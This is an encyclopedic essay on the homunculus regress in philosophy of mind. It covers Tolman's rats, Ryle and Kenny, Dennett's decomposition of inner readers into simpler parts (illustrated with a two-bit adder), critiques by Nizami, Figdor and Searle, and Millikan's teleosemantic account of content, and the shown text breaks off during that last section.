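# The homunculus regress and whether internal representations need a consumer

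## Why a stored representation seems to need a reader

The homunculus regress is an endless series of inner readers. It threatens theories that explain what a person, an animal or a machine does by representations inside it. A representation is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong, like a belief, or satisfied or unsatisfied, like a goal. A picture or a written note does nothing until someone looks at it, so an inner picture or note seems to need a reader too. But an inner reader, or homunculus (Latin for "little man"), would already have the ability that the theorist set out to explain. If the theorist explains that ability by a second reader inside the first, the second reader's ability needs explaining too, and so on. The problem is old in theories of vision, and it became a standard objection in the twentieth century, when psychologists began to explain behaviour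 by stored maps, rules and goals. Philosophers who accept inner representations generally think they can stop the series, but they disagree about where.

### A hungry rat

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained 56 rats to cross a round table, run through an alley and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again to a food box. On the test day they blocked the alley and set twelve long straight paths and six short ones around the table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 ran down the path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been, although no rat had used that path before. An even spread would have put four or five rats on each long path. Only nine per cent took the two paths nearest to the one they had practised, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training had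 taught them only a sequence of movements. However, a lamp stood just behind the food box, so the rats may have run towards the light. Tolman and colleagues answered that the light looked much the same from the two paths next to the one those 19 rats chose, and that only five rats took those two paths.

They concluded that the rats expected food at that location, but they defined expectation by what a rat does, leaving open what is inside it. By their definition, a hungry rat expects food at a place if, when its practised path is blocked and others are open, it takes the one that points straight to the place. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that even the "cognitive map" for which Tolman became famous two years later was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, and that later readers mistook it for a stored picture of the maze.

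Even if the rat's brain does hold a state that means "food is at the north-east corner", that state cannot move the legs on its own. Tolman and colleagues themselves observe that a person who has read that there is bread in the kitchen, but has no motive to fetch it, expects bread there without making any response. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought". Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Images and Plans*, quote the complaint and accept it, though they side with Tolman. They write that cognitive theorists found it so obvious that a hungry rat will go where it knows the food is that they never explained how this knowledge leads the rat to act.

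Suppose a robot's camera system detects food in the north-east corner and writes the corner's two coordinates to memory. The pattern of charge in the memory is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, here that food is at that corner. The stored coordinates don't move the robot by themselves, but if a steering routine subtracts the robot's present coordinates from them and sends the difference to the motors, the robot drives to the corner. The camera system is the producer of the representation, and the steering routine is its consumer, a part that depends on the representation to guide its work.

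"Food is at the corner" is a descriptive state, one that carries information about how things are. A goal such as getting food, or a command to turn the left wheel, is a directive state, one that shapes what the system does. A more elaborate robot might also have a planner, which compares possible courses of action against a goal and selects one. Tolman's rats explored the table for an average of three and a half minutes before committing to a path, which suggests, but does not prove, that they had something like a planner. A planner is the consumer that most resembles a little man, because people use their intelligence to compare and select.

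### The regress in steps

Few people would say that the steering routine understands the two numbers. The regress starts from the thought that a rat or a person does more than this, and that being guided by a representation takes understanding. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some inner states guide what a system does through their content.
2. An inner state guides a system through its content only if some part of the system understands it.
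3. A part understands an inner state only if it has inner states of its own that guide it through their content.
4. The states that a reader reads lie outside that reader.

The phrase "through their content" excludes effects that don't depend on content. A cookbook can hold a door open whatever recipes are in it, but a cook who follows one of them acts on its content. If a state guides a system in this second way, then by premise 2 the system contains a reader. By premise 3 that reader has states of its own, and by premise 2 again it contains a reader for those. By premise 4 each new reader is smaller than the one before, so the series can't loop back to a part that reads itself, and it never ends.

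Ordinary signs lend some support to the premise that guidance requires understanding. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1978 that "something is a representation only for or to someone" (quoted in Balderas Rosas, 2014, *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*). But Dennett also offers a way out by rejecting premise 3, since he thinks understanding can be the joint work of simpler parts, the simplest of which understand nothing. Ruth Millikan, who ties a state's content to the work of its consumer, rejects premise 2 because a consumer can use a representation without understanding it. Philosophers who explain content without appealing to a consumer can also reject premise 2. Others doubt premise 1, either because they think the inner states in question are causes with no content or because they think beliefs and goals belong to the whole animal rather than to any state inside it.

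An endless series is not in itself a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, where every number has a successor and hardly anyone minds that there are infinitely many. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, there must be infinitely many events too, which is a problem because physics gives good reason to think that past time is finite. An endless series of readers inside readers has the same kind of problem, since a brain has finitely many cells.

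The regress has a worse problem, which would remain even if brains were infinitely divisible. Suppose Anne has a bag of sugar because she borrowed it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, and so on forever. We can say where each person got the sugar, but not how there came to be any sugar in the chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ricki Bliss holds that such a regress is harmless if we want only to explain each member, but vicious if we want to explain how anything comes to have the property at all. A theorist of mind wants to explain how anything comes to understand. "This reader understands because the reader inside it does" might be true at every step and still not explain that. Stopping after three readers doesn't help, because the last reader's ability then has no explanation.

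As Keil notes in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften*, the objection applies only to someone who promised to explain an ability and ends up with a subsystem that has that same ability. It does not apply if the subsystem can do less than the whole.

### Earlier versions

The classic case is the inner viewer of the retinal image. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler asked why people see things upright when the image on the retina is upside down. According to Keil, he first guessed that a second lens in the eye turned it back. The puzzle arises only if someone sees the retinal image, and there is no second pair of eyes behind the retina to see it. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, recalls that Descartes warned against assuming such a viewer, but then ignored his own warning by holding that the soul encounters an image in the pineal gland, a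 small organ deep in the brain. Kenny accepts that a physiologist can map brain patterns onto the visible scene, but he objects to the claim that seeing consists in the mind's perceiving those patterns, because that inner perceiving is as puzzling as seeing itself.

Recent theories seldom mention an inner viewer, but Keil suspects that some still depend on one. In David Marr's theory of vision (1982), the visual system turns the pattern of light on the retina into a sketch of its geometry and, after a further stage, into a description of solid objects in space. Keil complains that Marr never says who or what receives the description. This complaint seems too quick, because the recipient might be another process, such as the one that controls a reaching hand, and such a process need not be a person. Marr's defenders would still have to explain what the process does with the description.

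The same pattern appears in theories of action. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that to act intelligently is first to consider a rule and then to carry it out. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle objected that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act had to follow an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever begin.

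Ryle argued that the regress arises at two points. First, the agent must pick the relevant rule out of thousands. A man about to rescue a swimmer should not be thinking of a cooking recipe, but if picking sensibly required prior reflection, he would have to pick that reflection sensibly too. Second, the agent must apply the rule to the case at hand. Rules are general, so no further rule can fully determine how to apply them, and a soldier does not become a shrewd commander just by endorsing the principles of Clausewitz. Ryle accepted that people often plan before they act, but he denied that an act owes its intelligence to the planning.

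Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, reports that Jason Stanley, who treats knowing how to do something as a kind of knowing that something is the case, accuses Ryle of setting up a straw man. Perhaps few people ever held the legend in so crude a form. Ryle's argument still rules out one tempting repair to the account of the rat. Adding a second stored sentence, "when hungry, go where the food is", gives the rat one more sentence to select and apply without getting it to move.

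In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein observes that someone can interpret any sign, such as an arrow, but the interpretation, once stated, is another sign that can itself be interpreted. One is then inclined to say that the meaning is "the last interpretation", the one that needs no other. Wittgenstein replies that any scheme of signs and interpretations has a bottom level, which nothing in the scheme interprets. Saying that every arrow can still be interpreted only means that the scheme could have had one more level. This makes the regress much less worrying, because the constant possibility of a further interpretation is as harmless as the fact that numbers never end. The regress becomes a problem when a theorist holds that someone must supply the further interpretation before the sign can guide anyone.

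Kenny named the mistake in "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971), defining it as the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects" (quoted in Keil). By this definition, a scientist who writes that the brain decides or the visual system guesses commits the fallacy, whether or not a series of readers follows. Kenny conceded that misapplying a word is not strictly a fallacy; the fallacy is to infer that what is true of a human being is true of the brain. He held that mental abilities belong to the whole human being and that the brain enables a person to exercise them, much as the brake mechanism enables a car to slow down.

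Balderas Rosas therefore treats the complaint about words, the regress, and the charge of dualism as three separate problems. Dualism is the doctrine that the mind is a separate substance from the body. For example, an engineer who writes that the steering routine "reads" the coordinates may break Kenny's rule, but the routine only subtracts and needs no reader inside it. Keil thinks critics can leave open what sorts of thing may properly count as thinking, provided they keep the regress argument.

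### Three separate questions

The question of whether a representation needs a reader conflates three questions. One is whether a state needs something downstream to have effects. If the effects are bodily movements, it clearly does, but this is not specific to representation. A clock's spring, for example, moves the hands only through the gears. Similarly, the robot's coordinates need a connection to the motors, and the rat's stored location needs a connection to its legs. Guthrie's complaint was that Tolman had not supplied one.

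It is much less clear whether a state needs something downstream to have content. Suppose an engineer cuts the link between the stored coordinates and the steering routine. The numbers now do nothing, but they still seem to be about the food, because the camera system wrote them when there was food in the corner and because of it. Suppose instead that she replaces the routine with one that steers away from the stored place. The numbers and the camera system are unchanged, but the numbers now work like a record of danger. A philosopher who thinks content depends on the producer will say that the content is the same and the robot misuses it, while one who thinks it depends on the consumer has reason to say that the content has changed.

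Neither answer settles whether the downstream part must be intelligent. Gears and subtraction routines are not intelligent. The regress gets much of its persuasive force from treating "something must use this state" as if it meant "someone must understand it". That step is easy to resist in the robot's case, but harder in the case of a rat that finds its old path blocked, explores the table for some minutes and then takes a path it has never run, because using the stored location well is itself the intelligence that needs explaining.

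## How Dennett replaces the inner reader with simpler parts

Daniel Dennett accepts that a representation needs a user, but he holds that the user can be a team of parts, each less able than the whole. Each part can itself be a team, and so on until the parts are so simple that a switch could do their work. The philosopher William Lycan named this view homuncular functionalism. (Functionalism is the doctrine that what makes a mental state the state it is is what it does, whatever it is made of.) The view is meant for the hard case of explaining a rat's or person's skill in using what it knows.

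### The case for stupid homunculi

The psychologist Fred Attneave defended inner agents in his 1961 essay "In Defense of Homunculi". He wrote that we fall into a regress "only if we try to make the homunculus do ...", a remark that *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes in order to attack it. Processes outside the homunculus can do some of the work. If the eye and the nerves behind it have already found the edges in an image, for example, an inner viewer doesn't have to find them. Attneave allowed a second homunculus inside the first and a third inside the second, provided that each had an outer layer of functions that the next one inside it lacked.

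In 1968 Jerry Fodor imagined a little man in the head who ties one's shoes by following a book of instructions. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, reads the story as ridicule, like Molière's joke about the sleeping potion that works by its "dormitive virtue". But Fodor also called the little man a "representative pro tem" for the instructions, which suggests a more serious purpose. The theorist may keep him as a placeholder as long as the instructions, once written out in full, mention no psychological process that still needs analysis. "Pull the left end until it is taut" might qualify as a final instruction, if a mechanism can carry it out, but "tie a bow" would not. Fodor can also answer Ryle's objection that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, because nobody has to consider an instruction that sets off a movement directly.

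Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, a collection first published in 1978, begins by making the sceptic's argument as strong as possible. Theorists of the mind, except behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, have generally posited inner representations, under names such as ideas, images, maps, schemas and hypotheses. The sceptic argues that each representation needs a homunculus, a user with some understanding, beliefs and goals. Psychology therefore needs homunculi, but they lead to a regress, so the sceptic concludes that psychology is impossible. Dennett calls this Hume's Problem. David Hume refused to posit an inner self that handles ideas and tried to make the ideas "think for themselves", with each one bringing on the next by association. Dennett thinks this approach could not have worked.

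Dennett found a better answer in how programmers worked in the 1970s. A programmer who wants a computer to answer questions in English first divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, all of which still sound like people. She then divides each of those jobs among less clever workers, and so on down to workers who need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. He concludes that a homunculus is a problem only if it has all the talent the theorist brought it in to explain.

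The same pages of *Brainstorms* describe a trade-off between the representation and its user. The rawer the representation, the more sophisticated its user has to be. To add two numbers from a photograph of handwriting, a user must be able to recognise digits. If earlier stages have turned the digits into a few electrical signals, a much simpler user can add them. This simpler user is less versatile, because it can do nothing with a photograph.

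Lycan, in a passage that Figdor quotes, asks for a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person they explain. Together with what Fodor and Dennett say about the bottom of the series, this gives three conditions for discharging a homunculus:

1. Each part does less than the whole to which it belongs.
2. The division into parts ends after finitely many steps.
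3. The last parts are mechanisms, whose behaviour one can describe completely without words like "know", "read" or "decide".

The second condition does not follow from the first, because a series can shrink at every step without ending, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It does follow if ability comes in whole units, such as the number of different cases a part has to handle, because a decreasing series of positive whole numbers must end. The philosopher Joseph Margolis, whom Nizami quotes, adds that the linked capacities of the parts must account for the capacity of the whole "without remainder". Listing stupid parts does not explain that capacity unless someone also shows that the parts, connected in this particular way, produce it.

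### Taking an adder apart

Suppose an engineer says that a small electronic unit "knows how to add" two whole numbers from 0 to 3. In binary, each number takes two bits, the left worth two and the right worth one, so 3 is 11 and 1 is 01. The unit has four input wires and three output wires. A high voltage on a wire stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. The unit outputs the right sum for each of the 16 possible pairs of numbers. For example, if the inputs are 11 and 01, the output is 100, which is binary for 4.

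The unit contains two one-bit adders. One takes the right-hand bits of the two numbers, a₀ and b₀, and outputs a sum bit s₀ and a carry c₁. The other takes the left-hand bits, a₁ and b₁, together with the carry, and outputs s₁ and a final carry c₂, which is the leftmost digit of the answer. For 3 + 1, the right-hand adder receives 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The left-hand adder then receives 1, 0 and the carried 1, outputs 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 100. The engineer can still say that these parts know how to add, but now only single bits. The left-hand adder handles eight cases and the right-hand one handles four. Neither contains anything that marks which column it works on. Only the wiring between them reflects the fact that the left column is worth twice the right one.

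Each one-bit adder consists of logic gates. An AND gate puts out 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The right-hand adder needs two gates:

s₀ = a₀ XOR b₀
c₁ = a₀ AND b₀

The left-hand adder needs five, because the result of a₁ XOR b₁ can serve twice:

s₁ = (a₁ XOR b₁) XOR c₁
c₂ = (a₁ AND b₁) OR (c₁ AND (a₁ XOR b₁))

None of the seven gates adds numbers. At most, an AND gate can be said to "know" whether both its inputs are on. This is about the level of Dennett's simplest homunculi, who only have to remember whether to say yes or no.

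The gates consist of switches. In an old-fashioned relay, current turns a coil into a magnet, which pulls a metal strip until it closes a circuit. Two such switches in a row pass current only if both close, which makes an AND gate. Two side by side pass current if either closes, which makes an OR gate. An XOR gate takes a little more wiring and works like the two switches on a staircase, either of which turns the lamp on or off. The magnet and the metal strip explain what a relay does, and saying that it knows there is current in its coil would add nothing to that explanation, so after three divisions there is no knowing left to explain.

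Nobody doubted that machines can add, so the example shows only what successfully discharging a homunculus looks like. Research would have to establish whether something similar is true of a rat that works out a new path. Dennett claimed only that artificial intelligence had solved Hume's Problem for very restricted systems, and he added that there might be other ways to solve it.

### Why the parts must do less

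Other sciences break the first condition without trouble. Richard Rorty pointed out that the bodies of the solar system revolve, and that the components of their atoms move in the same pattern. An animal may digest its food partly because a parasite in its gut digests it. Sober (1982) writes in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* that it seems "stupidity is the mark of the mental" if only psychologists must avoid such explanations.

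Sober does not believe that psychology is special in this way. If surgeons opened someone's head and found intelligent little men between the senses and the muscles, the discovery would explain very well how that person avoids walking into walls. So the hypothesis of smart homunculi has content, though it is wildly false. But smart homunculi can't explain an ability in general. A little man who looks at my retinal image might explain why I see this page now, but he can't explain what seeing is, because he sees too. Similarly, an engineer who opened the unit and found a smaller complete adder inside would learn why this unit gives the right sums, but not how anything adds. The parts therefore have to do less than the whole only if the theorist wants to explain the ability in general, which is what a theory of mind is usually for.

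Figdor goes further and denies that there is any fallacy in giving a part the same ability as the whole. She thinks we accept that both a planet and an atomic nucleus rotate because we are familiar with spinning things and have equations that determine what counts as rotating. She argues that psychology now has such equations too. In a model that Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, a person who must say whether a blurred image shows a house or a face accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and then answers. The model accounts for people making more mistakes when they hurry and taking longer when they try to be accurate. Researchers have since used it on fruit flies to find out whether a genetic flaw that also affects humans changes how the flies decide. They didn't know whether the model would fit flies until they tested it. If it also fitted a group of neurons inside someone's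 head, Figdor sees no reason to deny that the neurons decide in the same sense as the person.

This seems right about the word "decide", and such a finding would be informative. But the equations describe what a decider does, not how it does it. Figdor agrees that the explanation is incomplete until someone shows what mechanism gives the things at each level the ability. At the lowest level where anything decides, that mechanism can't contain another decider. Her argument therefore challenges the rule that ability must shrink at every step, but not the requirement that the series end in mechanisms. Margolis had questioned the same rule with the example of Freud, who explained even simple behaviour by a complex unconscious. Figdor remarks that many psychologists have rejected Freud's theory, but not because the unconscious was too sophisticated for the behaviour it explained.

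### Can a part know anything?

In 2003, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker generalized a complaint like Kenny's. They hold that only a whole animal sees, believes or decides, and that anyone who says a brain or a neuron does so commits the "mereological fallacy", from the Greek word for "part". By their standard, the sentence "the gate knows that both its inputs are on" is neither true nor false, because it makes no sense.

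According to Figdor, Dennett replied that parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of these abilities. His earlier view was closer to Bennett and Hacker's. Sober notes that in 1978 Dennett called it a category mistake to apply words like "see" and "believe" to a person's parts. The later reply is good enough for the adder, because the engineer can replace "knows" at every level with a table of inputs and outputs and lose nothing from the explanation. If Bennett and Hacker are right about the word, she has to phrase her explanation differently, but it still contains no homunculus.

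Figdor complains that Dennett wins this argument by changing what the words mean whenever someone applies them to a part. If scientists found a neural circuit that remembers, he could say that it was not real memory, whatever the evidence. The complaint is fair, but it concerns how much ability the intermediate parts have, and neither side thinks that the relay knows anything.

### Nizami's case against reduction

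Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett never get rid of the homunculus. By his definition, a homunculus has the full ability of its host, so a stupider one is something else under the same name. He also argues that nesting undermines control. If a homunculus controls two functions, and the homunculus inside it actually controls one of them, the outer one controls only the other. The same happens at every level, until the homunculus that was supposed to run the whole mind runs a single function. And since a neuron can't sit inside another neuron, homunculi made of neurons can't sit inside one another either.

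These points are fairly easy to answer using the adder. It makes no difference whether we call the one-bit adders homunculi, as long as they explain how the unit adds. The left-hand adder does nothing beyond what its five gates do, and Dennett would count this as a success, since the aim was to leave no controller with work of its own. The gates lie side by side inside the adder, just as platoons stand side by side on a parade ground and are nested only on the organisation chart. Nizami considers the army comparison himself but thinks such a structure cannot replace the classic nest of homunculi.

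Nizami also objects that Dennett puts the stupidest homunculi deepest in the brain, where most physiologists expect the most sophisticated processing. This is probably a misreading. Dennett says only that later users can be simpler than they would otherwise have to be, because earlier stages have done some of the work. Nizami finds it odd that Dennett does not credit Attneave, but an endnote to the relevant chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology*, cites both Attneave's essay and Fodor's article.

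The more serious objection comes from Margolis, who held that nobody knows how to reduce the intentional to the non-intentional, that is, how to explain purposes and states that are about something in terms of things that have neither. However small and numerous we make the parts, he argued, we still have to describe what they do as handling information. Nizami agrees, and points out that even picking the larger of two numbers is something that whole people do. A few gates can also compare two numbers, however, so the task does not require a person. But a child who understands addition can also use sums to share out apples, notice a mistake and say why it was one. The seven gates do none of this, and a defender of Dennett has to show that each of these abilities divides into simpler ones.

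Nizami prefers to say that abilities such as comparing and deciding emerge from the activity of the brain's enormous number of neurons. In a weak sense, this is also true of the adder, because its seven gates can add only when they work together. In the strong sense, nobody could derive the ability from the parts even in principle, so appealing to emergence means giving up on the explanation Dennett was trying to provide.

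### Dennett's second thoughts

Dennett twice changed his mind about replacing the little man in the brain with a committee. In his first book he made fun of theorists who did this, because it seemed only to make matters worse, as he recalled in the Big Think interview *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*. He later decided that a committee is progress if each member does only part of the job. Then, in *Competition in the brain*, a short essay for the website Edge, Dennett (2008) regretted the words "committee" and "machine".

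Dennett still thought the strategy of replacing the inner reader with a committee of simpler parts was basically right, but he had come to think that brains are less orderly than the word "committee" suggests. In a computer, every circuit gets the power it needs and a scheduler hands out processing time, so no component has to compete to survive. He now believed that neurons do compete for energy and raw materials, much like the single-celled organisms from which they descend, and that the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. He did not think this makes neurons conscious. He said his mistake was to have stopped the finite regress of homunculi "at least one step too early".

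He returned to the subject in a January 2013 Edge conversation, *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, where he still called the brain a computer, but one very different from a laptop. He suggested treating neurons as tiny agents and asking what they get out of their work. The web page *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc* reproduces his explanation of why neurons that have lost their usual job so readily take on another. By his account, an unemployed neuron stops receiving chemicals called neuromodulators, its receptors for them start to disappear, and it eventually dies.

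In 2008, Dennett still insisted that a machine could replace a single neuron. By 2017, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he had moved the bottom of the series inside the cell, and his examples of "motiveless automata" were the proteins and tiny tubes within neurons. He now described neurons as more enterprising than the obedient clerks he had once imagined. This change doesn't revive the regress, because a neuron that competes for energy still can't read a map or plan a route, and its parts are still mechanisms.

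Dennett's approach does raise a different problem, which Gessell and De Brigard (2018) point out in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. He now has two hierarchies, and they may not match. A psychologist who starts at the top might divide memory into a part that encodes and a part that retrieves, then look for those parts in the brain. A biologist who starts at the bottom asks what goals neurons and their networks have, and might find a network that predicts whether some property P is present. P may not appear in the psychologist's analysis of memory. If it doesn't, a researcher who records activity in that network during a memory test won't know which description the activity supports.

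Dennett could reply that office workers have private aims too, yet a clerk still files the letters, and the organisation chart describes her work correctly. This reply would be enough if the brain had parts that did the jobs on the psychologist's chart. Gessell and De Brigard worry that it may have no part that does the encoding or the retrieving. In that case the psychologist's division would be false, even though each part on the chart was suitably stupid. A decomposition that satisfies all three conditions shows how a system could have an ability without an intelligent reader inside, but finding out whether a given brain works that way requires looking for the parts.

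### Who counts the voltages?

In 1990 John Searle argued that one homunculus survives any such decomposition because it stands outside the series. A high voltage counts as a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. "Without the homunculus, there is no computation, just an electronic circuit", he wrote in a later book that Nizami quotes. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg made a similar point to Nizami, saying that in ordinary computers the homunculus is the programmer, who does all the planning and interpretation.

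The adder supports Searle to a surprising degree. If we keep the wiring the same but count a low voltage as 1 and a high voltage as 0, a pair of input wires that stood for n now stands for 3 − n, and three output wires that stood for s now stand for 7 − s. Inputs m and n then give the output 7 − ((3 − m) + (3 − n)), which is m + n + 1, so 3 and 1 give 5. Nothing inside the adder determines whether it computes m + n or m + n + 1.

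Still, Searle's observer is not the reader that started the regress. The relays close in the same order whether or not anyone interprets the voltages, so the explanation of how the unit works doesn't depend on anyone's intelligence. The observer's role is to say what the signals mean. This is not a problem for Dennett, who holds that we may describe a thing as computing if there are rules for applying the description and it lets us predict what the thing does. He says much the same about beliefs.

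The circuit's surroundings may also determine which of the two readings applies, which Searle thought only an observer could do. Suppose two counters send the unit the number of times a rat has pressed each of two levers, and the output makes a feeder drop the corresponding number of food pellets. The signals match the presses and the pellets if high voltages count as 1, but match neither if low voltages do. The numbers of presses and pellets are the same whichever convention we adopt.

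A critic might say that such signals are not real representations because they differ too much from human statements, paintings and maps. Dennett answers that pseudo-representations would then be enough for psychology. This protects his claim that the user of a representation need not be intelligent, but it does not establish which of the signals are about presses or pellets, or why. If someone replaced the feeder with one that counts low voltages as 1, two presses on one lever and one on the other would still put low, high, high on the output wires, but the new feeder would drop four pellets instead of three. As with the robot that steers away from the stored place, one can say either that the feeder misuses the signal or that the signal now means "four", and dividing the adder into smaller parts will not settle which is right.

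## Millikan's view that the user of a representation fixes its content

Ruth Millikan settles cases like the replaced feeder by asking what the parts are for. Suppose the engineer built the adder and the feeder to work together so that a rat gets one pellet for each press. Low, high, high then means three presses, because dropping three pellets does the feeder's job only if there have been three presses. If a technician later installs the wrong feeder, the signal still means three, and the new feeder responds to it incorrectly. The meaning would change only if someone redesigned the parts to work together under another convention.

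Nobody designed the rat's brain, so in Millikan's theory natural selection and learning take the engineer's place. She set out the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and more briefly in "Biosemantics" (1989), which gave the theory its usual name. It belongs to a wider family of theories, called "teleosemantics", that derive content from biological functions.

### What a part is for

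Millikan roughly describes an organ's proper function as something its ancestors did that helped spread the genes responsible for it, and so helps explain why the organ exists. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping. An organ also doesn't have to perform its function often. Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that an eye may blink uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out.

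A representation can be wrong because a part can fail at its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows that a simpler theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, has difficulty accounting for error. If Joan takes a small fox for a cat, the fox is among the causes of her "cat" state, so on this theory the state means "a cat or a small fox" and Joan has made no mistake. Millikan avoids this problem because a state's function doesn't change each time something unusual causes the state.

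Functions needn't come from genes. Speakers keep copying a word because of its effect on hearers, so words have proper functions too, and so do learned behaviours and tools. But our distant ancestors never saw a toaster, and Polo Camacho and Symons, in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, ask how a thought about one could have a function. Part of Millikan's answer is that a new state can inherit a function from the mechanism that produces it. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism for matching its background. If the mechanism produces a pattern that no chameleon has ever worn, that pattern still has the function of hiding this chameleon against its current background. Similarly, she thinks, a desire to climb Mount Everest backward can have a function although nobody has had that desire before. This explains how a novel state can have a function, but not how a brain comes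 to have a state for toasters in particular. For that, Millikan relies on learning within a lifetime.

### From function to content

A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The beaver that slaps is the producer of the signal, and the consumer is whatever in the other beavers makes them dive when they hear it. On Millikan's theory, we can find the content of the splash in three steps:

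1. Ask what the consumer did in earlier beavers that explains why beavers still have it. It got them away from danger.
2. Explain, in as little detail as possible, how it did so on the occasions when it succeeded. A splash came, the beavers dived, and a predator failed to catch them.
3. Ask what had to be true of the world for that explanation to work. There had to be danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger nearby.

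Millikan calls the explanation in the second step a Normal explanation, and the circumstances it mentions Normal conditions. She capitalizes "Normal" to mark it as a technical term, because these conditions may be rare. Artiga notes in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function, though hardly any sperm meet one. He summarizes the rule as follows: a descriptive state R represents S if S is what we must mention in the least detailed Normal explanation of how R's consumer performed its function.

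The splash can therefore mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms. Suppose that each dive uses 1 unit of a beaver's energy and that diving from a real predator saves it the equivalent of 100 units. If a fraction p of splashes is genuine, a beaver that always dives gains an average of 100p − 1 units per splash, which is positive when more than one splash in a hundred is genuine. Selection can then favour diving at every splash even if 95 per cent of splashes are false alarms. It would be hard to maintain that these splashes mean danger at all on a theory that signals mean what they reliably accompany.

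The rule covers a whole set of signals, because a splash at any place and time means danger at that place and time. Changing where or when the splash occurs therefore changes where or when it represents danger as occurring. The producer's job is to splash when there is danger. The producer and consumer depend on each other, since beavers would waste energy by diving at random noises, and a splash would protect none of them if they didn't respond to it.

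Millikan applies the same rule to beliefs, although a belief has many consumers and no single behaviour attached to it. Her example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. For this belief to help me keep dry, or to help me work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed, there must be an umbrella in the closet.

### States that direct

To illustrate directive states, Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same grocery list can serve as instructions for what a shopper should buy or as a record of what he has bought, depending only on how it is used. If the bag doesn't match the list, the bag is wrong in the first case and the list is wrong in the second.

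Millikan defines a representation as directive if it has the proper function of guiding its users to bring about what it represents. The users of a descriptive representation, by contrast, need the represented condition to hold already if they are to succeed. A desire for food is satisfied when the animal gets food, because the systems that make and use desires spread by producing desires worth fulfilling and then moving the animal to fulfil them.

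Most desires may go unfulfilled, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be fulfilled. Millikan says that such a desire still has its function, much as a blueprint for a house that nobody can build is still a blueprint. This leaves open when an inner state that sets off behaviour is a directive representation rather than a trigger.

### Bees, frogs and bacteria

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance that includes a waggling run. The run's direction and duration vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees follow the dance and then fly out. Suppose that in a certain hive one second of waggling corresponds to a kilometre of flight, and the angle between the run and the vertical equals the angle between the flight and the sun. A run of 0.8 seconds, pointing 40 degrees to the right of vertical, then means that there is nectar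 800 metres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The consumers are the mechanisms in the other bees that turn the dance into a flight. These mechanisms do their job of getting nectar in the Normal way only if there is nectar at that place. If an experimenter has since removed the flowers, the dance is false, even though the dancer and her followers have done everything right.

A frog darts out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. The frog's visual system is the producer of the signal, and the motor mechanisms that catch prey are its consumer. Those mechanisms exist because they fed earlier frogs, which they did only when there was food where the tongue landed. So the signal means something like "frog food here, now". If someone flicks a small lead pellet past the frog, the signal is false, even though the eye has responded as it always does. The rule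 also explains why the signal isn't about the light that reaches the frog's eye or the image on its retina, since the frog can't eat either of them.

The philosopher Fred Dretske introduced the third case in 1986. Certain marine bacteria do best without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so direct the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up to their deaths. Dretske wanted to call this a natural mistake, but whether it is one depends on what the magnets' function is. They are wrong if their function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but right if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the bacteria are just unlucky.

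Millikan's rule favours the first answer. Whatever moves the bacterium has helped bacteria survive by taking them away from oxygen, which it could do only when the magnets pointed that way. What else the magnets pointed at made no difference to the bacteria. The magnets therefore misrepresent the safe direction when someone holds a bar magnet nearby. However, it is much less clear than in the bee's case that there is a consumer here. The magnets simply turn the cell like a compass needle, while its swimming machinery pushes it along.

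### How much does the frog's signal mean?

The frog could not have eaten without oxygen or gravity either, so a critic may ask why its signal doesn't mean "there is oxygen here". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters answer that a signal's content can include only conditions specific to that signal, and there is just as much oxygen when the frog's brain isn't producing it.

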